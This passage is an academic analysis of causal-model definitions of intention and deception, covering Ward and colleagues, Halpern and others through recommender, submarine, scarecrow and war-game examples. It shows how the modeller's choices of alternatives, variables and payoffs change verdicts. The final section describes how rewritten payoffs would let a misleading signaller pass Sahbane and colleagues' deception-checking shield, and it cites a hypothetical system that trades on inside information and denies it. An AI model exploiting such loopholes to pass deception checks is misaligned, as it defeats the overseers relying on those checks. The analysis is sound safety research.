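Even when a system clearly has several options, the verdict depends on which ones the modeller compares. Ward and colleagues' recommender system can show comedy, drama or addictive content to each of two kinds of user, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 policies. Its own policy, always showing addictive content, scores 1, and the other eight fall into four groups.

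| Alternative policies | Number | Expected utility | What the system intends by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user watches | 3 | 1 | Nothing |
| Only comedy fans watch | 2 | 0.5 | That drama fans watch |
| Only drama fans watch | 2 | 0.5 | That comedy fans watch |
| Nobody watches | 1 | 0 | That both kinds of fan watch |

The first group includes the helpful policy, which matches each user's taste. The second includes "always comedy".

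On the looser reading, where one suitable alternative is enough, adding alternatives can create intentions but never remove them. With all eight in the reference set, the system intends both kinds of fan to watch. On the stricter reading, which uses the best alternative, the helpful policy ties with the system's own, so the system intends nothing. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system does intend the viewing, but this holds only on the looser reading or if the reference set leaves out the three policies that tie.

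The exact tie comes from the example's simple payoffs, but removing it does not bring back the intention. Suppose the helpful policy loses 0.01 for looking up each user's taste, and the addictive policy doesn't. The helpful policy's payoff is now 0.99. Fixing "the user watches" leaves it at 0.99, because every user already watches, while fixing "no lookup" for both kinds of user raises it to 1. The system therefore intends only to avoid the lookup when compared with the helpful policy, though it still intends the drama fans to watch when compared with "always comedy".

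Halpern treats this sensitivity as a reason for choosing the reference set case by case. In one example, Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which has a net value of 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. Intuitively, he intends to support both schools and clinics.

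Suppose the reference set contains both the second programme and doing nothing. Fixing the 5 schools raises the second programme to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is above the 8 needed. Fixing the 4 clinics lowers it to 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, and doing nothing would then earn only 4. On Halpern's definition, Daniel therefore intends to support only the schools. If the only alternative is doing nothing, fixing the schools gives 5 and fixing the clinics gives 4, so both are needed to reach 8, and Daniel intends to support both. Halpern concludes that the reference set should contain only the default of doing nothing. On the looser reading, Daniel intends both even if the second programme stays in the set, because the comparison with doing nothing is enough by itself.

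In Halpern's second example, an agent saves George rather than two other people, partly because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. When the alternative is doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. Halpern would like to say that he also intends to spare his shoes, but that follows only if the reference set includes the "moral" choice of saving the two.

In a third example, someone takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend. If the default is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the default is another job with the same pay, he intends only to impress her, since he would have had the money anyway. Both answers seem right, because the first explains why he took this job rather than none, and the second explains why he took it rather than the other job.

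Halpern gives several reasons for restricting the set of alternatives. There may be too many actions to compare, people often compare what they are doing with a default, and society may regard some other action as the right one. But in the examples, the alternatives are chosen to produce a verdict already reached by intuition. This works when people agree about the verdict, as they do about Daniel, but it cannot settle a dispute about whether an unfamiliar system intends something. Halpern acknowledges that people may disagree about the right model.

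Later work on intention in Markov decision processes has the same dependence. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, need no utility function. They compare a system's probability P of reaching an outcome with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy in a chosen set can achieve:

intention quotient = (P − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

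The *scope of agency* is the gap between the highest and lowest values. A quotient near 1 is evidence of intention if the scope is large enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explicitly defines intentional behaviour "among policies in" the set.

When analyzing a car that hit a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude unreasonably slow driving, such as stopping when no other road user is nearby, because the comparison would be unfair. This exclusion can reverse the verdict. Suppose the car's policy has a 0.5 chance of a collision, the most dangerous policy has a 0.6 chance, and crawling along has none. The quotient is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If the analyst excludes crawling and the safest remaining policy has a 0.48 chance, the quotient falls to 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. With thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25, the same driving goes from evidence of intention to evidence against it. Excluding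 crawling may be fair, but the verdict can then depend on what the analyst counts as unreasonably slow.

If the rock's only policy is "fits", its scope of agency is zero, which is correct. If the modeller adds "too small" as a second policy, the scope and the quotient both become 1.

### Can a general rule settle the choice?

Research on harm has a similar problem. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action that whoever applies the definition must supply. Suppose a patient dies after receiving no treatment. A passer-by with no duty of care did no harm, because the default was not to treat, but a doctor whose guidelines required treatment did cause harm, because the default was to treat. In their example, half of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do, so withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.3 relative to treating.

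In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Richens and colleagues regard this flexibility in choosing the default as an advantage, because whether an action was harmful depends on what it is compared with. They also warn that checking an action against every possible default can give counterintuitive results, and they require anyone who claims that harm occurred to justify both the utility function and the default.

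A rule for intention could avoid some of this case-by-case justification, and the simplest is to include every policy. On the looser reading, this gives sensible verdicts about Daniel and the recommender, but it also implies that the rock intends to stop the water and that Bob intends Tom to live. The rule covers only the policies the model permits, so a modeller can still add an option by giving the decision another value.

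Another rule is to include only policies the system could actually have followed. The rock then has no alternatives and intends nothing. But a thermostat with its present wiring also has only one policy, and so does a trained recommender with a fixed program that uses no randomness. If the rule also allows policies that the makers could have built into the system, the thermostat and the recommender have alternatives again. The natural rock still has none, because nobody made it. But a stone plug cut to fit the pipe would have alternatives, and it would count as intending to stop the water even though the intention was the stonemason's.

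A third option is to use a known safe policy as the alternative. For the recommender, this is the helpful policy, and compared with it the system intends nothing, which contradicts Ward and colleagues' verdict. Under this rule, a recommender that already follows the helpful policy also has no alternative, so it could never intend anything, even though it gets people to watch by matching their tastes. A safe policy is more useful for asking what a system gains by departing from it, and Sahbane and colleagues' deception-checking program takes a reference policy as an input.

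Intention could also be comparative, as harm is for Richens and colleagues. On that view, the recommender shows addictive content *rather than only comedy* so that drama fans will watch, but their watching gives it no reason to prefer addictive content to the helpful policy. Both statements can be true without there being a single correct reference set. But stating the comparison doesn't help when the decision is invented, since the rock would still count as fitting the pipe, rather than being too small, in order to stop the water.

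## Can side effects become intended when outcomes are merged or renamed?

When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, the fire also destroys Alice's car. Ward and colleagues give the payment and the car separate variables, and only the payment affects Bob's utility. Suppose, to make the case harder, that Bob is sorry about the car. The payment is worth 10 to him, the loss of the car costs him 2, and he has no use for the garage. Burning it then has a utility of 8. His only alternative is to leave the garage alone. (The numbers and calculations in this section are not from the literature unless the text credits them to a source.)

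| What is fixed while Bob leaves the garage alone | Payment | Car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Intact | 0 |
| Car destroyed | No | Destroyed | −2 |
| Payment made | Yes | Intact | 10 |
| Both | Yes | Destroyed | 8 |

Fixing the payment alone satisfies the inequality, because 10 is more than 8. Fixing both the payment and the car also satisfies it, but subset-minimality excludes the car because the payment is enough on its own. Bob therefore intends only the payment.

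Now the modeller replaces the two variables with one, "the aftermath", whose four values are the four combinations of payment and car. Each combination has the same utility as before. The fire produces the value "paid and car destroyed". The modeller can fix either the aftermath or nothing. Fixing nothing gives Bob 0 and fixing the aftermath gives him 8, which satisfies the inequality. Bob therefore intentionally causes "paid and car destroyed".

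Subset-minimality cannot undo the merger because it can remove variables from the set and settings from the lists, but not part of a value. The only set smaller than the one containing just "the aftermath" is the empty set, which fails.

Merging variables also changes what the thermostat intends. Under the comfort utility it did not intend to use electricity, but if one variable records both the temperature and the meter reading, it intends "comfortable, electricity used" in a cold room. More generally, suppose a single variable records everything the decision affects, and the decision affects utility only through that variable. Any policy that does better than some alternative then intentionally causes the recorded value, including any side effects, in at least one setting. Ward and colleagues set out to capture what lawyers call direct intent, which excludes the almost certain side effects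 of what a person is aiming at, but their definition cannot separate aims from side effects when one variable records them all.

A defender could deny that intending "paid and car destroyed" means intending the car's destruction, but would then also have to deny that Bob intends to be paid, because the merged model has no variable for the payment alone.

A merged variable may sometimes be the right one. Halpern discusses a trolley heading for five people. Pulling a lever diverts it onto a loop of side track, where it hits one person and stops. Suppose each death lowers the agent's utility by 1, so pulling the lever has utility −1 and leaving it has utility −5. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, fixing the hit raises the utility of leaving the lever to −1, the same as pulling it, while fixing only the death lowers it to −6. The agent therefore intends to hit the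 person but not to kill him. If the modeller drops the variable for the hit and lets the death itself stop the trolley, fixing the death raises the utility of leaving the lever to −1, so the agent intends to kill. Halpern thinks the second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him.

### Copying a variable under a new name

The shop's telephone line plays "We open at nine" to every caller, and the alternative is silence. With an action-matching utility, the line counts as intending only its playing of the message and the resulting utility.

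Next, we can add a variable called "the caller has been told *p*", where *p* is the proposition that the shop opens at nine. Its equation copies the action, and the utility now depends on the copy. Both policies earn what they earned before. Silence earns 0 with nothing fixed and 1 with the new variable fixed, so the line counts as intending that the caller has been told *p*. But the variable would have the same value if the caller had put the phone down. Only its name connects it to the caller, and the definition uses only values and equations.

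Copying one variable can also change whether another counts as intended. In an example that Halpern credits to Sander Beckers, a student loses 1 unit of utility by studying. Studying leads to good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades lead to a job, also worth 10, so studying gives her 19 in total. If she doesn't study, fixing only the job gives her 10, but fixing the grades brings the job as well and gives her 20. Fixing the grades is enough to make not studying better, so she doesn't count as intending to get the job, which seems wrong. Halpern's remedy is to add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which equals the grades variable and takes over its value of 10. If she doesn't study, fixing only the accomplishment or only the job now gives her 10, while fixing both gives her 20. This pair is therefore a minimal set too, and she now counts as intending to get the job.

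Here the copy improves the verdict, but the student's choices and payoffs are the same in both models. Halpern concludes that intention depends on the choice of variables.

### Removing the outcome from the utility

A modeller can also make an intention disappear. Suppose Bob's utility is 8 if he burns the garage and 0 if he doesn't, with an arrow directly from his decision and none from the payment or the car. Both policies give him the same utility as before. Fixing the payment no longer makes leaving the garage alone better, so Bob intends to start the fire but not to be paid.

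This works for any outcome. The decision and the setting determine every other variable in the model, so the modeller can calculate the utility directly from those two, provided the utility may have arrows from variables that show the setting. Rewriting the thermostat's comfort utility this way produces the action-matching utility, and each of the thermostat's four policies scores the same under both. With the same rewriting, the signaller in the war game no longer counts as intending the target's decision.

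### The earlier definitions of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two definitions of intention. In the first, an agent *intends to affect* a variable if it belongs to a minimal set of variables such that, if they were fixed at the values the agent's action would produce, the best alternative in the reference set would be at least as good as that action. Ward and colleagues call this "intention to influence". The main difference from their own definition is that this one fixes each variable in every setting at once, so it identifies a variable but not a particular outcome.

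Halpern's example is a doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may kill him. Suppose the operation succeeds 30% of the time, the patient dies if it fails or isn't performed, and survival has a utility of 1 and death 0. Operating then has an expected utility of 0.3, and not operating has 0. If the patient's fate were fixed at whatever the operation would produce, not operating would also have an expected utility of 0.3. The doctor therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but this result doesn't distinguish intending survival from intending death.

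Under the second definition, an agent *intends to bring about* a value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible under its action, and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. So the doctor intends the patient's survival even if the patient dies.

Ward and colleagues discuss a robotic brain surgeon in the same position and also conclude that it does not intend the patient's death. In settings where surgery fails, the patient dies whether or not the robot operates, so no minimal list includes those settings. The definitions differ on failed attempts because the 2024 definition counts the robot as intentionally causing survival only in settings where the patient survives.

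The 2024 definition replaced Halpern's second definition, which can miss an agent's actual reason for acting and can also count lucky outcomes as intended. Suppose the recommender's user falls asleep with the app running 20% of the time, which earns the system 5, and is otherwise equally likely to want comedy or drama. Viewing while awake earns 1. Always showing addictive content earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and always showing comedy earns 1.4. The best possible value of "viewing" is viewing while asleep. Under the older definition, the system therefore intends the user to view while asleep, which it cannot influence. It doesn't intend the user to view while awake, even though that is its reason for showing addictive content. Under the 2024 definition, the system intends viewing while awake but not viewing while asleep.

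However, the discarded clause would sometimes have cleared Bob. Suppose the wind carries the fire away from Alice's car half the time. Burning the garage now earns (8 + 10)/2 = 9. With the merged variable, leaving the garage alone earns 4 or 5 if the aftermath is fixed in one setting, and 9 if it is fixed in both. Under the 2024 definition, Bob still intentionally causes "paid and car destroyed" when the fire reaches the car. Under Halpern's second definition, he intends only "paid and car intact", because 10 is better than 8. The clause no longer clears him if the fire is certain to reach the car, or if he doesn't care about the car, since the two values then tie.

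### Using the agent's own variables

One way to restrict the modeller is to insist on the variables that the agent itself uses. Ward and colleagues do this for Louis, who runs over a man without knowing that he is the uncle Louis wants to kill. Suppose Louis could have missed the man instead, and that he assigns a utility of 10 to his uncle's death and −5 to a stranger's. In Louis's own model the victim is a stranger, so the utility is −5 for running him over and 0 for missing him. Missing him is better even with no outcome fixed, so Louis intends nothing. An accurate model has a single variable for the man's death, and the utility is 10 for running him over and 0 for missing him. Fixing the death raises the utility of missing him to 10, which makes the two options equal, so Louis intends the death.

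The accurate model gives the wrong answer because it merges two things that Louis distinguishes. By the same standard, Bob's payment and Alice's car need separate variables, since Bob would count a payment with the car unharmed as a success. The standard also supports Halpern's remark about the trolley, but it has the awkward implication that two people could pull the same lever with the same preferences and only the less imaginative one would intend to kill.

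*Causality* (2018) describes a method for inferring the causal arrows in a decision-maker's model from preferences among acts whose payoffs depend on a variable. If all indirect routes from the car to the payment are blocked, and intervening on the car doesn't change Bob's preferences among bets on the payment, then the car does not directly cause the payment in his model. But the method starts from a given list of variables, so it can't establish whether the list should contain "payment" and "car" or only "aftermath". A thermostat has no preferences among bets, and it is uncertain which variables, if any, a language model uses.

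### Allowing only variables that can be set separately

Another restriction would be to use separate variables for things that can change separately, and one variable for things that can't. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock make two points that suggest this rule. They advise against using different variables for logically related events, and they point out that if a single variable represents the hits of two thrown rocks, a modeler can't intervene on each hit independently.

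The rule handles the simple cases. The modeller must split "the aftermath" because an insurer can pay Bob without anyone destroying the car. If "this line has told the caller *p*" means no more than "this line has played the recording", one can't be true without the other, so the modeller must remove the copy.

The rule is less helpful when several quantities depend on one another by definition. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. A standard causal model can't represent this relation among all three, because it would allow someone to set them to values that don't add up. The paper adds constraints and a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its equation. The definition of intention uses standard models, so a modeller following the rule would keep only two of the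 three quantities.

Whether a side effect counts as intended can then depend on which two outcomes are merged. Suppose a program prescribes a drug and scores 1 if total cholesterol, here LDL plus HDL, ends below 165. The drug lowers LDL from 160 to 120 and, as an unwelcome side effect, HDL from 50 to 40, so the total falls from 210 to 160.

| Variables in the model | What must be fixed for "no drug" to score 1 | Is the fall in HDL intended? |
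|---|---|---|
| LDL and HDL | Both, since either alone leaves the total at 170 or 200 | Yes |
| HDL and total | Total only | No |

Both models are accurate, and in each of them the two variables can change separately.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a related difficulty. The hours a person spends on four activities must add up to 24, so more time on one means less on another, and nothing determines which of the two a change of lifestyle intervenes on. The definition of intention involves fixing an outcome, which is an intervention, so it does not clearly apply to such variables.

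Some contrived variables also satisfy the rule. We can describe Bob's case with the fate of the car and a variable called "match", which is "yes" if the payment and the destruction both happen or neither does. All four combinations are possible, and together the two variables determine whether Bob is paid. Match is "yes" whether Bob burns the garage, which destroys the car, or leaves the garage alone, which keeps the car intact.

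Fixing match at "yes" therefore changes nothing and leaves the alternative at 0. Fixing the car as destroyed, with no payment, turns match to "no" and gives −2. Fixing both gives 8, because Bob is paid and the car is destroyed. Neither variable is enough alone, so the pair is minimal, and Bob counts as intentionally destroying a car that he would rather have spared. The model correctly predicts what happens if someone smashes the car or withholds the payment. The natural objection is that Bob doesn't think in terms of "match", but this objection again appeals to the agent's own variables.

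### The problem of closeness

This problem is older than causal models of intention. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, examines the view that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to aim at, either as an end or as a means. She imagines cavers with a stick of dynamite, trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. Foot finds it ridiculous to suggest that they could claim they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death.

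When the man's death and his being blown to pieces are separate variables, the 2024 definition supports the cavers' view. The utility is 1 if the opening clears and 0 otherwise, so using the dynamite yields 1 and waiting yields 0. If we set his death to true, waiting still yields 0 because his body would block the opening, but if we set "blown to pieces" to true, waiting yields 1. Under this definition, the cavers intend to blow him to pieces, and his death is a side effect.

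Foot gives two answers when she discusses an operation that crushes a fetus's skull to save the mother. The crushing and the death may be one event under two descriptions, and even if they are two, they are "much too close" for the distinction to apply. In a causal model, both answers amount to merging the variables, which makes the death intended. But merging also made Bob intend to destroy the car. Foot asks for a criterion of closeness and then sets the difficulty aside. Without one, people could be said to intend only the narrowest description of what their plan needs, and McMahan (1994) writes in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the doctrine then becomes "limitlessly permissive".

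The rule about separate setting gives Foot's answer for the cave, because nobody can survive being blown to pieces, so the rule merges the explosion's effect on the person with their death. But it also merges the removal of a cancerous womb early in pregnancy with the death of the fetus, which defenders of the doctrine usually count as a side effect. If the rule merges only outcomes that are logically inseparable, it merges neither pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear way of separating such cases has emerged.

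Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, comes close to the formal definition. He compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to lower enemy morale, with a tactical bomber, who destroys a factory and foresees the same number of deaths. He considers whether each would have called off the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. If only that belief changes, neither would, because each still expects to achieve his aim. If everything that follows from it changes too, including beliefs about what happened earlier, both would, because the tactical bomber would infer that his bombs had missed the factory. The terror bomber alone would call off his raid if the change extends to the effects of the deaths but not to their causes. An intervention in a causal model likewise changes a variable's effects but not its causes. Bennett accepts that this test separates the two intentions, though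 he sees no moral importance in the difference. He uses only examples in which nobody disputes which events are distinct, so the test doesn't help with merged outcomes.

Bennett also argues that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends. The formal definition can still count the deaths as intended, because dead people seem dead, so an accurate model has an arrow from death to seeming dead. If making the deaths happen without a raid would lower morale just as much, the bomber intends the deaths as well as the appearance. This reasoning doesn't show that the cavers intend the man's death, because his death alone does nothing for them.

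Warren Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness at all. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose and leads to their harm. The cavers do, since what they intend to do to the man kills him. Bob does not, since his plan doesn't make use of Alice or her car. In *Quinn on Double Effect* (1993), Fischer, Ravizza and Copp reply with the case of Jack, who wants Sam out of the library and lures him to a coffeehouse with a false story. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Quinn's test groups this case with the cave, although Jack meant Sam no serious harm.

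Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the aspect that served the agent's purpose. That would exclude Jack's case, because Jack needed Sam's absence from the library, and the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam. But then the terror bomber could say that she needed only the appearance of death, and Fischer and colleagues conclude that the problem of closeness has returned. In a causal model, the dispute is about whether "out of the library" and "driving to the coffeehouse" should be one variable or two.

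*What have I done?* (Chappell, 2013) rejects closeness as a criterion and relies on the ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Nobody ordinarily describes blowing a man to pieces as anything other than killing him. This approach fits the cave well, but ordinary understanding may already include a moral judgment. Experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so a modeller who merged variables by common sense could build blame into the model. Common sense also helps less with the telephone line, because people can say that a recording "told" them the opening hours without having decided whether it intended anything.

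## Can an honest signaller or a scarecrow be classified as a deceiver?

Intending to influence someone is not yet deceiving them. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ only if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ. A modeller who chooses S's utility can usually satisfy or defeat the intention clause. The two clauses about belief look more like plain facts, but they also depend on choices the modeller makes. (The numbers and calculations in this section are not from the literature unless the text credits them to a source.)

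### A truthful message that noise reverses

In the 2023 abstract, Ward and colleagues describe one submarine honestly reporting a minefield's location to another, with noise garbling the message. They call this inadvertent misleading. Suppose the minefield is equally likely to be east or west, the noise reverses one message in ten, and the receiver acts on the message it receives.

The natural utility for the sender is 1 if the receiver acts on the right side and 0 otherwise. An honest sender has an expected utility of 0.9. A sender that always names the wrong side has 0.1, because the receiver then acts on the right side only when noise reverses the message. If the receiver's decision is fixed in both settings where the message arrives intact, lying has an expected utility of 1.0, which satisfies the inequality. Fixing it in only one of them gives 0.55, which is too low. So the honest sender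 intends the receiver's decision when the message arrives intact, but not when noise reverses it. The receiver's belief is false only when noise reverses the message, so the clauses never all hold in the same setting and the sender is not a deceiver.

That result depends on the 2024 definition of intention. The 2023 abstract uses an older idea, that an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. A receiver that always acted as though the field were east would be right half the time, and so would one that always chose west. The two decisions tie for best, so under Halpern's version of the older idea, the sender intends both, including whichever is mistaken. The abstract's clauses then make the honest submarine a deceiver, which contradicts the abstract's conclusion.

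The 2024 definition avoids this problem, but it returns if we change the sender's utility to 0 when the noise reverses the message and the receiver is still right, and 1 otherwise.

| Sender's policy | Message intact | Message reversed | Expected utility | With the receiver's error fixed in both reversed settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Receiver right, 1 | Receiver wrong, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
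| Lying | Receiver wrong, 1 | Receiver right, 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With nothing held fixed, lying scores lower than honesty. Holding the receiver's error fixed in one of the two settings where noise reverses the message raises lying's score to 0.95, and holding it fixed in both raises the score to 1.0. The sender therefore counts as intentionally causing the receiver's error in both settings.

The belief clauses also hold. Suppose the field is east and the sender reports "east", but the receiver gets "west". Let φ be "the field is west". The receiver acts as though φ were true and would have acted differently if it had seen that φ was false, so it falsely believes φ. The sender would have reported "west" if it had seen that φ was true, but it reported "east", so it does not believe φ. On these payoffs, the submarine therefore counts as deceiving its partner one time in ten, even though its report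 is true.

An honest sender never incurs the penalty in this utility, so its behaviour would never be evidence against the model. A human could have the same payoffs. For example, an engineer testing the line might send true messages because she wants every fault to produce a visible error. It would still be strange to say that her true messages deceived anyone.

Going back to Carson's wording, which requires the deceiver to intentionally cause the *false belief*, doesn't help. The modeller can add a variable for whether the receiver is wrong and make the utility depend on it. Fixing that variable at "wrong" in the reversed settings gives the same 1.0 for lying, so the sender also counts as intending the false belief.

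The construction needs noise that reverses the message. If the noise replaced the message with a random one, the receiver's decision in those settings would not depend on the sender, and Theorem 7 of the 2024 paper would rule out any intention to cause it. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a spy who tries to lure submarines into minefields. If a submarine misses the signal and enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that. When the noise reverses the message, the receiver's decision still depends on the sender, because a lie would have led the receiver to the right decision.

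### A scarecrow and a well-informed crow

A scarecrow stands in a field whether or not the farmer is there. The farmer is present with probability 0.3. From a distance, a crow can see only whether there is a figure in the field. Landing is worth 1 to the crow if the farmer is absent and −5 if he is present, and staying away is worth 0.

Because the scarecrow always stands, the crow always sees a figure and learns nothing from it. Landing would be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8 on average, so the crow stays away. If it saw no figure, it would know that the farmer was absent and would land.

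The modeller can treat the scarecrow's posture as a decision between standing and lying flat, with a utility of 1 if the crow stays away. Standing has an expected utility of 1. Lying flat has an expected utility of 0.3, because the crow then stays away only when the farmer is there. If the crow is guaranteed to stay away when the farmer is absent, the expected utility of lying flat rises to 1, which satisfies the inequality. The scarecrow therefore counts as intentionally causing the crow to stay away when the farmer is absent.

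Let φ be "the farmer is present". A crow that could see whether the farmer was present would stay away if he was and land if he wasn't. The actual crow stays away, so it believes φ, and φ is false in the setting where the scarecrow's intention holds. The scarecrow stands whether or not φ is true, so it does not believe φ, and it deceives the crow 70% of the time.

People say that scarecrows fool crows, though they would usually credit the farmer with the trick. The definition classifies the scarecrow and the farmer the same way, because a model of the farmer's decision to put up the scarecrow can have the same arrows, payoffs and probabilities as the model of the scarecrow.

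The crow's supposed false belief is odder, because this crow has the probabilities exactly right. It knows that the farmer is probably absent, and it stays away because a mistake would be so harmful. With these payoffs, it stays away whenever the probability of a farmer is above 1/6. The 2023 abstract equates belief with *acceptance*, which means acting as though one were certain. By that standard, a person who takes an umbrella on a 30% chance of rain can count as believing that it will rain. The scarecrow keeps this crow from learning that the field is empty, which is closer to concealing a truth than to planting a falsehood.

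### Why the non-belief clause is so easy to satisfy

Under this definition, anything that would act the same whether or not it saw that φ was true has no belief about φ. A post, a recording and a stuck switch therefore satisfy the non-belief clause with no further work by the modeller.

The clause exists to excuse honest mistakes like that of the tennis umpire, who would have called the ball out had she seen that it was out. But it does not excuse a broken line-calling machine that announces "in" for every ball to players who accept its calls. We can assign the machine a utility of 1 when the player accepts the ball as in, and let the alternative be a machine that always announces "out". The broken machine gets 1, while the alternative gets 0, or 1 if the player's acceptance is held fixed. When the ball is out, the player is misled, and the machine does not believe its own call because it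 ignores the ball. The machine therefore counts as a deceiver even though it cannot see the ball.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gives the related example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, so a researcher who judges only by the sequence of events would call it deceitful that often. The clauses can produce the same result. The second coin flip doesn't depend on whether the system traded, so the non-belief clause is met. Suppose the user believes the report, and the modeller assigns a utility of 1 when the user concludes that there was no trade. The coin-flipper then gets 0.5 on average, and a system that always admits trading gets 0. If the user's conclusion is held fixed in the two settings where the coin-flipper denies trading, the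 system that always admits trading also gets 0.5. The coin-flipper therefore intends that conclusion, and it deceives the user in the quarter of cases where it trades and denies it.

A stricter clause might require S to believe that φ is *false*. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) surveys some definitions that require this and others that require only that the deceiver not believe the proposition. Starace and colleagues move towards the stricter version in their adaptation for algorithms, which adds the condition that the algorithm would behave differently if φ were true.

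On either wording, the scarecrow, the broken line-caller and the coin-flipper no longer count as deceivers, because none of them responds to φ. The signaller in the war game, who defends whether strong or weak, doesn't respond to φ either, so the stricter clause would also exclude the definition's own standard example of a deceiver. Of all these cases, only the honest submarine would still count as deceiving, because it responds to the position of the minefield and knows that the receiver has it wrong.

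It works better to look at what S knows than at how it responds. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. The nearest equivalent in a causal model is an information arrow, which shows what an agent can observe when it decides. The weak signaller has an arrow from its type, and a scarecrow has none from the farmer. A modeller could draw one anyway, since a scarecrow that "sees" the farmer and stands there regardless behaves like any other scarecrow. But a scarecrow obviously receives no physical signal from the farmer, so this requirement is harder to get around than one that depends on a utility the modeller chooses. The honest submarine can still be classified as a deceiver under this requirement.

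### What would the target have done if it had known?

Whether the target T believes φ depends on the policy T would follow if it could observe φ. T never follows that policy, and T's actual policy doesn't determine it, so someone has to specify it.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) makes the dependence explicit. It adds an arrow from the fact to the target's decision and assumes that the target then plays a best response, which requires a utility for the target. For the 2023 war game, the abstract simply states that a target who could see the signaller's type would attack only a weak signaller, which is reasonable given the target's payoffs.

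A vending machine releases a drink for any disc of the right weight. Nine in ten customers carry a coin, and the tenth carries a worthless metal slug of the same weight. All of them know which they have and insert it either way. The machine has no way to use the information that a disc is a slug, so it would still release the drink if someone supplied that information. It therefore has no belief about the disc, and nobody can deceive it.

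Suppose we give the machine a utility of 1 for selling a drink for a coin, −1 for releasing one for a slug, and 0 for refusing. If it could tell coins from slugs, its best response would be to release drinks only for coins. Since it releases a drink for the slug, it "believes" that the slug is a coin. The customer with the slug intends the machine to release the drink, because walking away would be just as good if the drink came anyway. The customer therefore deceives the machine.

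Other payoffs reverse the roles. Suppose the machine gains 20 from releasing a drink for a slug (perhaps its owner collects slugs) and loses 1 from releasing one for a coin. Its best policy is still to release a drink for every disc, with an expected payoff of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, against 0 for refusing them all. But if it could tell the discs apart, it would release drinks only for slugs, so it "believes" that every disc is a slug. The customers who count as deceiving it are therefore those who use real coins.

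The same freedom undermines the stricter clause about S's own belief. Suppose standing up lowers the scarecrow's payoff by 0.01, and the modeller uses best responses to work out what it would do if it could see whether the farmer was there. With the farmer there, lying flat yields 1 and standing yields 0.99. With the farmer away, lying flat yields 0 and standing yields 0.99. It would stand only in the farmer's absence, so a scarecrow that always stands acts as though it had seen that the farmer was away. It therefore counts as believing φ to be false, and as a deceiver even under the clause that was supposed to exclude it. The same method does not work for the war-game signaller, because it already observes its type and defends anyway.

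An experimenter can test a crow's beliefs by letting it see the farmer leave and watching whether it lands. Nobody can run a similar test on a vending machine without building a different machine. Language models fall between the two, because they respond to new information but not always in a way that reveals a belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that trying to change what a model believes may instead lead it to play a role or mislead deliberately, and that it is hard to tell which has happened.

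### Rewriting the payoffs to clear a deceiver

In the war game, the target attacks only when it sees a retreat. Against this target, a strong signaller gets 3 for defending and 0 for retreating, and a weak one gets 2 for defending and 1 for retreating. A modeller can write these four payoffs directly into the signaller's utility, drawing arrows to it from the signaller's type and action but not from the target's decision.

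Every policy yields the same utility as before in each setting. But the target's decision no longer lies on a path to the signaller's utility, so fixing "no attack" when the signaller is weak now leaves honesty at 2.8, below the 2.9 for always defending. The intention clause therefore fails, and the signaller is not a deceiver, although it misleads the target as often as before.

The rewritten payoffs would also affect the deception-checking program that Sahbane and colleagues built, which would then report no deception. In each setting, the program checks whether S intends T's decision relative to a reference policy, whether S and T believe φ, and whether φ is true. It reports deception if all the clauses hold in any one setting. Sahbane and colleagues call the procedure sound and complete because it covers every setting, but that guarantee applies only to the game and proposition the user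 enters.

They use the program as a *shield* during training, so that the signaller can adopt a policy with a higher payoff only if the check finds no deception. Under the rewritten payoffs, the shield would allow the signaller to always defend. Their other safeguard trains the signaller as though its action had no influence on the target. Under the original payoffs, the signaller then gains only by taking the action its type prefers, so it learns to be honest. Under the rewritten payoffs, there is no influence to remove, and defending still gives both types a higher payoff. Both methods would therefore allow the policy that they prevented in the published experiment. This could matter in practice if someone estimated the payoffs from past games against the same target, because both versions would fit those games equally well.

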